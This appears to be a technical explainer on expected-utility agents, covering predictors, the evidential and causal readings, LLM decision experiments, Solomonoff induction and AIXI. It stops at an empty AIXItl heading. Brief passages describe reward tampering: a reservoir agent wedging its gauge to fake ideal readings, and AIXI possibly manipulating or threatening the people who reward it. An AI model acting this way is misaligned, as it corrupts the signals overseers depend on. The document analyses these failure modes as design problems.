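# Choosing actions by the expected utility of predicted futures: predictors, time budgets and the hazards of prediction

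## The basic idea and its terms

Expected utility theory describes how to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. Philosophers mostly treat it as a standard for good decisions, and economists often use it to predict what people will do. It can also be used to design a machine that predicts the possible results of each available action, scores them, and takes the action with the highest average score. Such a machine is an agent, the term writers on AI use for a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals.

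The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose a household robot packs the walker's bag. The robot has two candidate actions, meaning actions it will score before choosing: pack the umbrella or leave it at home. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has to carry it, which is worth 5 on the robot's scale. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains (worth 0) and stays dry and unburdened if it doesn't (worth 10). Packing the umbrella scores 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the robot packs it.

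A *world*, in the vocabulary for this kind of agent, is one complete way events could go, as far as the agent's scoring takes account of them. Completeness is needed because a fragment of a world often has no fixed worth. In the Encyclopedia's example, a bathing suit is worth more on an outing to the beach than on one to the tennis courts, so "I have a bathing suit" cannot carry a score, while "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" can. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each world a number, higher for worlds the agent is built to prefer. A *probability distribution* gives each world a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The *predictor* is the component that takes what the agent knows, together with a candidate action, and returns such a distribution. *Expected utility* is then the average utility of the possible worlds, with the predicted probabilities as weights.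 The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*),

where the sum runs over all worlds *w*, P(*w* | *a*) is the probability of *w* given *a*, and U(*w*) is the utility of *w*.

This formula needs more than a ranking of worlds. Suppose the robot's three scores were 4 for dry with the umbrella, 2 for wet and 8 for dry without it. The order is the same as before, but leaving now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for packing, so the robot leaves without the umbrella. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes no choice. Whoever builds the agent therefore has to decide how much worse getting soaked is than carrying an umbrella, which is much harder than deciding which is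 worse.

Philosophers also disagree about what "given *a*" should mean. Evidential decision theorists read it as ordinary conditional probability, so that an action counts as evidence about the world. Causal decision theorists count only what the action would bring about. The two readings agree about packing an umbrella, since packing one is no evidence of rain, but they recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. There, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A forecaster has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take it alone, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. If she is right nine times in ten, whichever the player does, and utility is counted in dollars, then on the evidential reading the closed box alone is worth $900,000 and both boxes are worth $101,000. On the causal reading, taking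 both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, because the choice cannot change its contents. The designer of a predictor has to decide which of these probabilities it should estimate.

### Being describable by the formula and computing it

One argument for ranking actions by an average is based on the long run. By the laws of large numbers, an agent that takes the same gamble many times independently will very probably earn close to the gamble's expected value per round. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists weaknesses in this argument: many choices come up only once or a few times, and successive trials are often not independent, as when a failed course of antibiotics makes the next one more likely to fail.

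The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern laid a different foundation in 1944. They began with preferences among lotteries, a lottery being a set of possible results with a probability for each. To prefer one lottery to another, for present purposes, is just to be disposed to choose it. As Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, states their theorem, an observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

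- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and some third lottery Z to a gamble at the same odds between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when X is likely enough, and will keep Y when Z is likely enough.

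The theorem does not describe what goes on inside the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, several philosophers have objected that being representable by a probability function and a utility function is different from having them. An observer who can represent a person as maximising expected utility, with beliefs that obey the laws of probability, can also represent the same person as failing to maximise it, with beliefs that break those laws. The observer cannot tell from the choices alone which description is right.

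A *decision procedure* is the steps an agent actually carries out to choose. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* compares two game-playing programs. A chess program that searches far ahead chooses by forecasting, picking its move by the expected result of that move and the replies to it. A program that has learned to play the video game Pong may have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle, and may simply repeat whatever won before. In a stable game, forecasting and repeating past successes are hard to tell apart from outside. Natural selection produces spiders whose webs catch prey, much as a forecaster might, but it works only from past reproduction, so it did not immediately adjust when humans took up birth control. An agent that forecasts can adjust as soon as its predictor takes in the change.

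Like a chess program, an agent that decides by prediction actually computes expected utility, or an approximation to it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and the statistician Leonard Savage later derived them from the agent's preferences. But an agent that computes expected utility needs a component to produce the probabilities, and that component can be wrong.

### The argument from exploitation

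According to a well-known argument, capable agents will end up behaving like expected-utility maximisers whatever their designers intend. The argument rests on what philosophers call a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example. A new academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has his original offer back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process. This is possible because the academic's preferences form a circle, which transitivity forbids.

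Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument that Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, based on such cases. In his reconstruction, traders could lead any agent that breaks the axioms into a guaranteed loss. Developers and competition will put heavy pressure on AI systems to be competent, and competent systems avoid guaranteed losses. Advanced systems will therefore satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem they will act as if they maximised expected utility. Bales thinks every step of the argument fails, though he finds something in it worth keeping.

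Bales's objection to the money pumps themselves is that nobody has found one for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible result, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. This behavior may be odd, but it doesn't lead to a certain loss. Bales adds that a system built to promote wellbeing might behave this way by design, if it assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering. Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments for the other three axioms, concedes that he has only something close to one for continuity.

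Completeness is more contested. Thornley describes an agent that has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. If the agent were indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg, so it must have a gap in its preferences. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg less a dollar, which would leave it a dollar poorer. It can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if it knows the coming offers and can think ahead. Gustafsson instead assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach, and he argues against escaping money pumps by sticking to a plan. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds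 when the aim is to model behaviour, but he does not work this out. Whatever the answer for rational people, an engineer can give a machine a record of the offers it has refused, so Thornley's policy looks available to AI systems.

Bales doubts that full immunity to exploitation is worth the effort, so pressure for competence may not remove exploitable preferences. A weakness does no harm until somebody knows of it, wants to exploit it and is in a position to do so. Agents with consistent preferences are also still vulnerable to fraud, threats and better-informed traders, and the effort of making preferences consistent could instead go into, say, understanding financial markets better. Bales's counterexample is company boards, which survive fierce competition even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. On a board of three, for example, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y,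 Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X.

Bales's remaining objection is that the conclusion would be empty anyway. Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. An observer can still describe this apparent money pump as maximising expected utility, by assigning the agent a utility function that ranks a banana at time 1 above an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 above a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 above a carrot at time 3. Any behaviour can be made to fit in this way if the observer is free to choose the utilities, so the description is informative only if something independent limits which utilities the agent may have.

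Bales still thinks that pressure for competence will probably push systems closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise come, especially in situations that they often meet and in which they risk being exploited. That reading of the evidence seems about right, but it concerns outward behaviour and gives little reason to expect that a system calculates expected utility internally if nobody designed it to. The charge of emptiness has much less force against a machine with an explicit utility function and predictor, because an observer is no longer free to make them up.

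### Whether real systems fit the model

Some people who work on AI safety hold that no system of practical importance will be an expected-utility maximiser. They point out that language models acquired most of their abilities by imitating human text, not by scoring outcomes. Bales draws a computational objection from cognitive science. Maximising expected utility is intractable when the world is described in fine detail, and this applies equally to a system that merely acts as if it maximises, because its dispositions would have to embody a solution to the same problem. He regards this as a real difficulty but not a refutation. A coarser description makes the calculation feasible, and a feasible procedure may approximate the ideal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to expected-utility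 theory even as a standard for rational choice: infinite or unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

Defenders of the model can grant nearly all of this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is sceptical of the exploitation argument and calls expected-utility maximisation "undeniably a substantive assumption", but adopts it as the standard assumption about instrumental rationality in the machine learning and AI safety literatures. The model is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so a theorist can use it to reason about how an agent will pursue goals without first knowing what they are. Tarsney also notes that language models which are not very agentic on their own become more so inside a larger system that makes plans and acts on them. Weaker formal models exist, some without continuity and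 some without completeness as well, but Bales worries that they may constrain behaviour so little that they predict almost nothing about what an agent will do. Expected utility remains the clearest formal account of goal-directed choice because it has no equally precise competitor. That is a reason to use it, but it doesn't show that a given system fits it. Bales would use several models side by side. Researchers have begun to test whether current language models decide by maximising expected utility.

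A machine can be built to follow the formula, but its designer must still choose a predictor to supply the probabilities. Two robots with identical utilities may pack differently if one uses a weather forecast and the other uses the average for the month. The designer must also limit how long the agent can compute before it acts, because no computer could finish the sum over every possible world. In theories of bounded optimality, the goal is to find the best program that a limited machine can run. Finally, making predictions can itself affect the world. The formula scores the consequences of each candidate action but leaves out the effects of working out those scores. For example, a robot might wake the whole household to ask about the clouds, and the formula would not count the disturbance.

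## The decision loop, step by step

An agent that chooses by expected utility has to do more than evaluate the formula. It must take in observations and draw up a list of possible actions before it can score anything, and once it has acted it must start again. A minimal version of the procedure fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
knowledge ← what the agent knows at the start
repeat:
    observation ← read the sensors
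    knowledge   ← update(knowledge, observation)
    candidates  ← list_actions(knowledge)
    for each action a in candidates:
        P     ← predict(knowledge, a, time_limit)
        EU[a] ← sum of P(w) × U(w) over all worlds w
    best ← the action with the highest EU
    carry out best
    knowledge ← update(knowledge, "I did best")
```

The parts pass different types of object to one another:

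| Part | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| update | old knowledge and an observation | new knowledge |
| list_actions | knowledge | a finite list of actions |
| predict | knowledge, one action, a time limit | a probability for each world |
| U | one world | a number |
| the sum | the probabilities and the utilities | one score for the action |
| the choice | a score for every action | one action |

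The agent's knowledge can be as simple as a log of everything it has observed and done. This loop gives every action the same time limit, which is a crude rule for when to stop predicting. If a full list of worlds would be too long, the predictor can return a sample of worlds drawn according to their probabilities, and the agent averages their utilities.

The predictor does not take utilities as an input, and U scores a world regardless of how likely it is. An engineer can therefore replace the predictor without changing the utility function. The separation also lets an inspector check, after a mistake, whether the agent misjudged the chance of a bad outcome or gave too little weight to avoiding it.

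The agent can only choose an action that is on its list. This hardly matters for a sluice gate with three settings, because the list can include all of them. But a program that writes emails has more possible actions than it could ever score, so the process that draws up its list determines much of the decision before scoring begins.

### A reservoir before rain

Suppose an agent controls the gate of a reservoir above a town, and either heavy or light rain will fall overnight. Keeping the gate closed is ideal if the rain is light, because the town keeps its supply for the summer, but disastrous if the rain is heavy. A world here is a pair such as "heavy rain, gate open". The gate does not affect the weather, so the predictor gives the same chance of heavy rain for every action.

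| Action | Utility if heavy | Utility if light | Score at 0.30 | Score at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 90 | 50 | 62 | 68 |
| Half-open it | 60 | 70 | 67 | 65.5 |
| Hold | 0 | 100 | 70 | 55 |

At noon the predictor estimates a 0.30 chance of heavy rain. Opening the gate scores 0.30 × 90 + 0.70 × 50 = 62, half-opening scores 67 and holding scores 70, so the agent holds.

Suppose the barometer then falls, as it does before 84% of heavy rains and 44% of light ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, raises the chance of heavy rain from 0.30 to (0.30 × 0.84) / (0.30 × 0.84 + 0.70 × 0.44) = 0.45. On its second pass through the loop, the agent uses the same utilities with this new probability. Opening the gate now scores 68, higher than both alternatives, so the agent opens it.

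If *p* is the chance of heavy rain, the table gives scores of 50 + 40*p* for opening the gate, 70 − 10*p* for half-opening it and 100 − 100*p* for holding. Holding and half-opening tie when 30 = 90*p*, at *p* = 1/3. Half-opening and opening tie when 20 = 50*p*, at *p* = 0.40. The agent therefore holds when *p* is below 1/3, half-opens between 1/3 and 0.40, and opens the gate above 0.40.

An agent that knew the weather would never half-open, so half-opening is the best choice in the middle range only because the agent is unsure. If the predictor returned only the most likely world, the agent would never half-open either, and it would also do worse at 0.45. Light rain is still likelier there, so the agent would hold, which is worth 55 on average, while opening is worth 68.

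### Learning that one acts, or intervening to act

In this example the action carries no news about the rain. Often an action does carry news about things it doesn't cause, and then the evidential and causal readings of "given *a*" require different predictors. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write out the difference for an agent whose surroundings contain a hidden state *s*. The agent cannot observe *s*, which may influence both what the agent does and what it observes next. If *e* is the next observation, the evidential probability is

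P(*e* | *a*) = Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) × P(*s* | *a*),

and the causal one is

P(*e* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) × P(*s*),

where both sums run over the hidden states. The notation do(*a*), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that an intervention sets the action to *a* and cuts every influence that would normally run into it. The two formulas differ only in the last factor. An evidential agent revises its opinion of the hidden state on learning what it is about to do, and a causal agent does not.

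Newcomb's problem tends to make the evidential agent look clever, since it ends up rich. Everitt and colleagues add a case that favors the causal agent. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. Infected people are more likely to pet kittens, so an evidential agent treats petting as evidence that it is infected, and refrains. A causal agent pets the kitten because it reasons that petting cannot cause an infection.

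A designer can build the evidential reading into a predictor by accident. Suppose the reservoir's records come from a human operator who watched the sky to decide what to do with the gate. He opened it on half the days, held on the other half, and never used the half-open setting. Heavy rain followed on 80% of the days when he opened the gate and 10% of the days when he held, or 45% of days overall. A predictor fitted to these records returns a 0.80 chance of heavy rain given "open" and 0.10 given "hold". Opening then scores 82 and holding scores 90, so the agent holds. But an agent that cannot see the sky faces a 0.45 chance of heavy rain whatever it does with the gate. At that chance, opening scores 68 and holding scores 55, so opening is the better of the two.

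An evidential decision theorist could reply that the operator's habits are no evidence about an agent that decides differently, so the predictor should not have used the records this way. That seems right, but someone still has to correct the predictor. A predictor of P(*w* | do(*a*)) makes this correction automatically if its causal model is accurate. Everitt and colleagues argue that situations structured like Newcomb's problem are fairly common, because people constantly predict one another's choices somewhat better than chance. They expect the problem to be more acute for AI systems, since a forecaster may be able to read the system's source code.

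### Scoring worlds or scoring observations

In the pseudocode, U takes a world as input. Some designs apply U to the agent's observations instead, as Everitt and colleagues do in their formulas. This is convenient because the agent always has access to its observations, but it changes what the agent has reason to do.

Suppose the reservoir agent's utility depends on its water gauge's reading, with 100 for a reading at the ideal level, and the agent has a fourth action available, which is to hold the gate and wedge the gauge's float at that level. An accurate predictor will correctly forecast an ideal reading in both heavy and light rain, so this action scores 100 and no gate setting can beat it. If utility instead depends on worlds, the action scores 70 at the noon forecast, the same as holding the gate alone, because wedging the float doesn't help the town. The agent then also has a reason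 to keep the gauge working, because it will need good readings for its later predictions.

Hibbard (2015) calls this problem self-delusion in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and argues that model-based utility functions avoid it. These functions take their input from the agent's model of the environment, so observations affect the score only as evidence about what is happening.

The designer then has to identify the relevant things inside the model. This is easy when engineers wrote the model. Hibbard's example is the self-driving car of his day, whose model of streets and pedestrians was mostly designed by humans and simpler than its passengers' mental models. He expects future systems to learn models more complex than people's, which would make it hard to build safeguards into them. Defining a utility function over such a model would also be hard, because the designer would have to find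 whatever in it corresponds to a flooded town.

If utility is defined over worlds and depends on how satisfied people are, an agent might also raise its score by altering the people. To address this, Hibbard proposes evaluating what happens at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time.

### Predicting the agent's own later actions

The reservoir agent repeats the loop, so the result of what it does now depends partly on what it will do later. Suppose that, after the afternoon forecast of 0.45, a fully reliable radar report will arrive at nine in the evening. The agent will still have time to open the gate then, but it can't recover water it has already released.

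If the predictor assumes the gate will stay where the agent puts it, holding has an expected utility of 55 and opening has 68, so the agent opens the gate. A better predictor also forecasts the agent's choice at nine. The agent will open the gate if the radar shows heavy rain, for a utility of 90, and keep holding if it shows light rain, for a utility of 100. Holding for now therefore has an expected utility of 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 100 = 95.5, so the agent waits.

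The predictor needs to forecast what the agent will actually do, even if that is foolish. Suppose the program will be busy with a maintenance job at nine and will not reconsider the gate. If the predictor assumes that the program will still make the sensible choice then, holding gets a score of 95.5 when it is worth 55.

Everitt and colleagues use a recursive formula to calculate the value of an action under a given policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of actions and observations. For each possible next observation, the formula adds the observation's utility to the value of the action the policy assigns next. The value of the current action is the average of these sums. The agent can calculate these values backwards from the last step, where only the final observation remains to be predicted.

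They also warn of time inconsistency, in which the agent plans a later action and then changes its mind although everything has gone as expected. One cause is that the agent always looks the same distance ahead, so the last date it considers keeps moving forward. For example, suppose an agent has water to sell at a price that rises every day, and it looks only one day ahead. On Monday it plans to sell on Tuesday. On Tuesday it considers Wednesday's higher price and decides to wait, and as long as the price keeps rising it never sells. An agent that counts everything up to a fixed final date does not have this problem.

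The choice between evidential and causal prediction matters here too. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the forecaster has not yet made her prediction, because it predicts that it would take both boxes without the contract. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it expects to take only the closed box anyway. But it declines an offer to look inside the closed box before choosing, because it predicts that it will take both boxes once it knows the contents.

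Evidential theory also has two versions when an agent makes a sequence of choices. Suppose the agent from the kitten example can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Illness has a utility of -10, seeing the doctor -4 and petting a kitten +1. One version treats only the next action as evidence. An agent using it has learned nothing about its health yet, so it goes to the doctor. The other version treats the agent's whole policy as evidence. An agent using this version expects to refuse to pet any kitten it meets, takes this as a sign of health and skips the doctor. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal theory does not split into two versions, because planned interventions provide no extra evidence about the hidden state.

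### A plan and a working system

Orthogonal, an AI alignment research organisation, has proposed an agent that takes its goal as an explicit input. The goal would consist entirely of mathematics, and the program would return actions that pursue it across the worlds its users probably inhabit. Orthogonal's leading candidate for the goal is a construction called QACI. The organisation rejects goals that point to a concept inside the system's own model because it thinks such concepts can break or change as the system learns. It first wants a goal that would lead an unlimited computer to act well, and then a limited program that pursues that goal well enough. The plan specifies the program's inputs and outputs, but the program itself still has to be designed.

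A working system exists on a much smaller scale. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, use a language model to carry out most of a single pass through the loop. The user supplies a goal, a list of actions and some background documents, and the system goes through four steps:

1. The language model lists the unknown factors that matter to the goal, with a few possible values for each. A state is one combination of values, so *k* factors with *l* values each make *l* to the power *k* states.
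2. The model rates each value on a six-point scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Ordinary code turns the ratings into probabilities, treating the factors as independent of one another, and draws a sample of states.
3. The model ranks small batches of state-action pairs by how well they serve the goal. A statistical procedure converts the rankings into a utility for each pair.
4. Ordinary code averages the utilities for each action and returns the action with the highest average.

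DeLLMa's model estimates the probabilities of states without reference to the action, so the method assumes that actions do not influence states, as in the reservoir example. It therefore does not have to choose between evidential and causal prediction. It also does not have to consider later actions, because it makes only one choice.

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 farming problems and 120 stock-picking problems. In the farming problems, the model read a 2021 government report and had to pick the fruit that would bring in the most money the following year. In the stock problems, it saw two years of monthly prices and had to pick the share with the best return over December 2023. With its largest samples, DeLLMa using GPT-4 chose the best option in 73.3% of the farming problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering,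 scored 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly, at a similar cost. When the lists of options were long, simpler ways of prompting GPT-4 often did worse than random guessing.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The 120 farming problems cover every possible set of two or more fruits from the same seven, all in the same year. A method that identified only the most profitable fruit would already get 63 of them right. Accuracy also depends partly on luck, since a sensible choice under uncertainty can turn out badly.

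In a further test, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with a uniform distribution, in which every value of a factor is equally likely. At the smaller sample size used for this comparison, farming accuracy fell only from 60.0% to 58.3% with GPT-4, but from 40.8% to 32.5% with Claude 3. At least for GPT-4, most of the benefit seems to have come from making the model compare actions in many concrete situations, rather than from the forecast probabilities. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about the method.

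### Tests of language models' own choices

DeLLMa does the final arithmetic outside the language model. Other researchers have asked whether models that choose on their own act as if they had done the same arithmetic.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which outcome they preferred in many pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders, because models' answers can depend on the order, and fitted a utility to every outcome. Then they asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For an expected-utility maximiser, a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The gap between the lottery's utility and this average shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for uncertain events whose probabilities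 the question left out, such as a party winning an election with one of several possible candidates.

The researchers also asked the models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is a clear tendency but leaves many answers that the fitted utilities do not explain. The lottery questions with stated odds also reveal little about prediction, because the model does not have to estimate the probabilities itself.

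In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had models supply the probabilities themselves. They offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, each with a $1 reward for success and a $1 penalty for failure. For each contract, the model gave its chance of success and then accepted or declined. The researchers ran 512 such series and selected the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted only the contracts it could complete would have earned an average of 50 cents per contract offered, and one that accepted every contract would have earned nothing on average.

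A rational agent should accept whenever its chance of success exceeds some threshold, which may depend on how much money it has made so far. The models followed this rule quite consistently. Barkan and colleagues then used these thresholds to work out each model's utility for money, *u*. At the threshold *p* an agent is indifferent, so *p* × *u*(*m* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*m* − 1) = *u*(*m*), where *m* is its profit so far. All the utility functions rose with profit, as a rational agent's should, but this adds nothing to the evidence from the thresholds, because any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 makes the function rise.

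The models chose fairly consistently but still decided badly because their stated chances of success were too high. All of them remained overconfident after repeated failures, and GPT-4.1 made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could solve. Barkan and colleagues infer that the models are risk-averse, since their thresholds for accepting contracts were higher than they would need to be to maximize profit. But the experiment cannot distinguish a risk-averse model from one that seeks only profit and acts on a lower probability than it states. Each model also gave its probability and decision in the same reply, so the probability may have influenced the decision simply because it came just before it.

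Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoided this by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort on four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They sampled 200 cases for each task and repeated each case five times. A model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

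The tests make no assumption about the model's utilities and allow for some randomness in its choices. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model uses, then also knowing its decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill. But if a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, diagnoses the disease in only one group, and that group turns out to have the disease more often, then its decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

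All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how badly they failed, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision cut the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama, and by about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 at high effort. The improvement was clear in eight combinations, the change was too small to distinguish from zero in seven, and the prediction became slightly worse for DeepSeek on the crying task.

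The other test checked whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on the fever task. In the remaining six, the results were compatible with decisions that stay the same over part of the range.

These experiments suggest that a model's stated probabilities are a fair but incomplete guide to its choices. The more favorable result from Barkan and colleagues may be partly due to the shared reply, though the tasks and models also differed.

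Yamin and colleagues separately checked whether the language models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. A forecast made before a piece of evidence arrives should equal the average of the forecasts that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities. In the reservoir example, the barometer falls with probability 0.56, which raises the forecast to 0.45. Otherwise the forecast drops to about 0.11. The weighted average is the original 0.30. The language models usually broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical model trained on the true frequencies, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

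## The ideal predictor and its time-limited versions

The decision loop works with any predictor that returns a probability for each world. If computing time were unlimited, a strong candidate would be the method that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1964. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what produces the agent's data.

### Every program as a hypothesis

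To use the method, choose a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and write programs and data as strings of bits. Once the agent has observed a string *x*, each program whose output begins with *x* gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. All other programs drop out. The total weight that remains is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*)),

where the sum runs over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1) / M(*x*), the share of this weight held by programs that print a 1 next. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short explanations count for most, but a long one keeps some influence for as long as it fits the data.

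The hypotheses can also be programs that return probabilities. Bayes' rule then reduces a program's weight relative to programs that gave a higher probability to what happened. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) point out in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that this version is equivalent to the first.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the main guarantee, which applies to data from any computable probability distribution. It limits the total error, meaning the expected squared difference between the predicted and true probability of each bit, summed over all time. This total is at most about 0.35 × *K*, plus a constant, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the distribution. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 350 plus the constant, even over an endless series of forecasts, so the errors must shrink towards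 zero. The agent only needs to assume that the source is computable.

The reservoir example shows how the weighting affects a decision. Suppose only two programs remain, and both fit the past data equally well. A 3-bit program gives heavy rain a probability of 0.2. A 4-bit program, which takes much longer to run, gives it 0.9. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling, so the mixture's forecast is 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.9, or about 0.43. The agent opens the gate because, with the utilities used earlier, it does so whenever this probability is above 0.40.

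If the time limit excludes the slow program, the agent forecasts heavy rain with probability 0.2 and holds. Under the full mixture's probabilities, holding has an expected utility of about 57 and opening about 67, so the time limit lowers expected utility by about 10 points. The limit also affects what the agent can learn. If heavy rain falls, Bayes' rule raises the slow program's share of the full mixture from 0.33 to 0.69, and the mixture's forecast for a similar night rises to 0.68. The time-limited agent would still forecast 0.2 after any number of wet nights, because its mixture never includes the slow program.

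### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's agent AIXI puts Solomonoff's predictor into the decision loop. The programs now take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards, a reward being a number that the environment sends to the agent. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice at time *t* as

*a*ₜ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)).

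The terms are easiest to read from right to left:

- The last sum is the predictor. It adds the weights of all programs *q* that, given the past actions and a possible series of future ones, print exactly the past observations and rewards followed by one possible future.
- The square brackets contain the utility of that future, which is its total reward from now until *m* steps ahead. The number *m* is the look-ahead.
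- Each of the other sums runs over the observations and rewards that could follow an action, and so takes an average over them.
- Each "max" stands for a later action. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, given what it will have seen by then.
- "Arg max" returns the action that gives the whole expression its highest value. AIXI takes this action.

The weights do not add up to 1, but this does not affect any decision, because rescaling them would multiply every action's score by the same number. The programs take actions as inputs rather than predicting them, so AIXI never treats its own choice as evidence about which program is right. Similarly, the causal agent described earlier does not treat its choice as evidence about hidden states.

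AIXI's rewards are part of what it observes, so it has the same problem as the reservoir agent that could wedge its gauge. Hutter accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He expects AIXI to resist tampering with its own reward signal because, he argues, tampering probably wouldn't help it survive in the long run. But under the formula, survival matters only for the rewards it brings, so this argument fails if the agent can tamper and still survive.

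*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function over histories of actions and observations. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future have little effect on its value; otherwise there may be no best policy. The general utility function brings AIXI closer to the expected-utility formula, but it still scores what the agent observes and does, not the state of the world.

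### Why no computer can run it

Suppose a program could compute Solomonoff's predictor. A second program could then call the first and always print the bit to which it assigns the lower probability. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor should soon learn it, yet the predictor gets every bit wrong. So no program can compute the predictor. Filan and colleagues use this argument against fast versions of the predictor, and observe more generally that no predictor that learns every sequence in one of these classes can itself belong to the class.

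The practical obstacle is that some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them. A computer can estimate M(*x*) by running more and more programs for longer and longer, and the estimate rises towards the true value. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) relies on this property. But nobody can tell how far the estimate still has to rise.

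AIXI's choices are even harder to compute, because the agent has to compare the scores of different actions, and it cannot tell from two rising estimates which will end up higher. AIXI's hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI itself does not meet this condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI may therefore not be among the hypotheses, in which case the guarantee that predictions converge no longer applies.

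AIXI also ignores how long a computation takes. In Hutter's example, the agent has to decrypt a message using only the public key. A short program can do this by searching for the key's prime factors, so AIXI needs very little data to learn how. On a real computer, the search would take far too long to be useful.

### AIXItl: a limit on length and time

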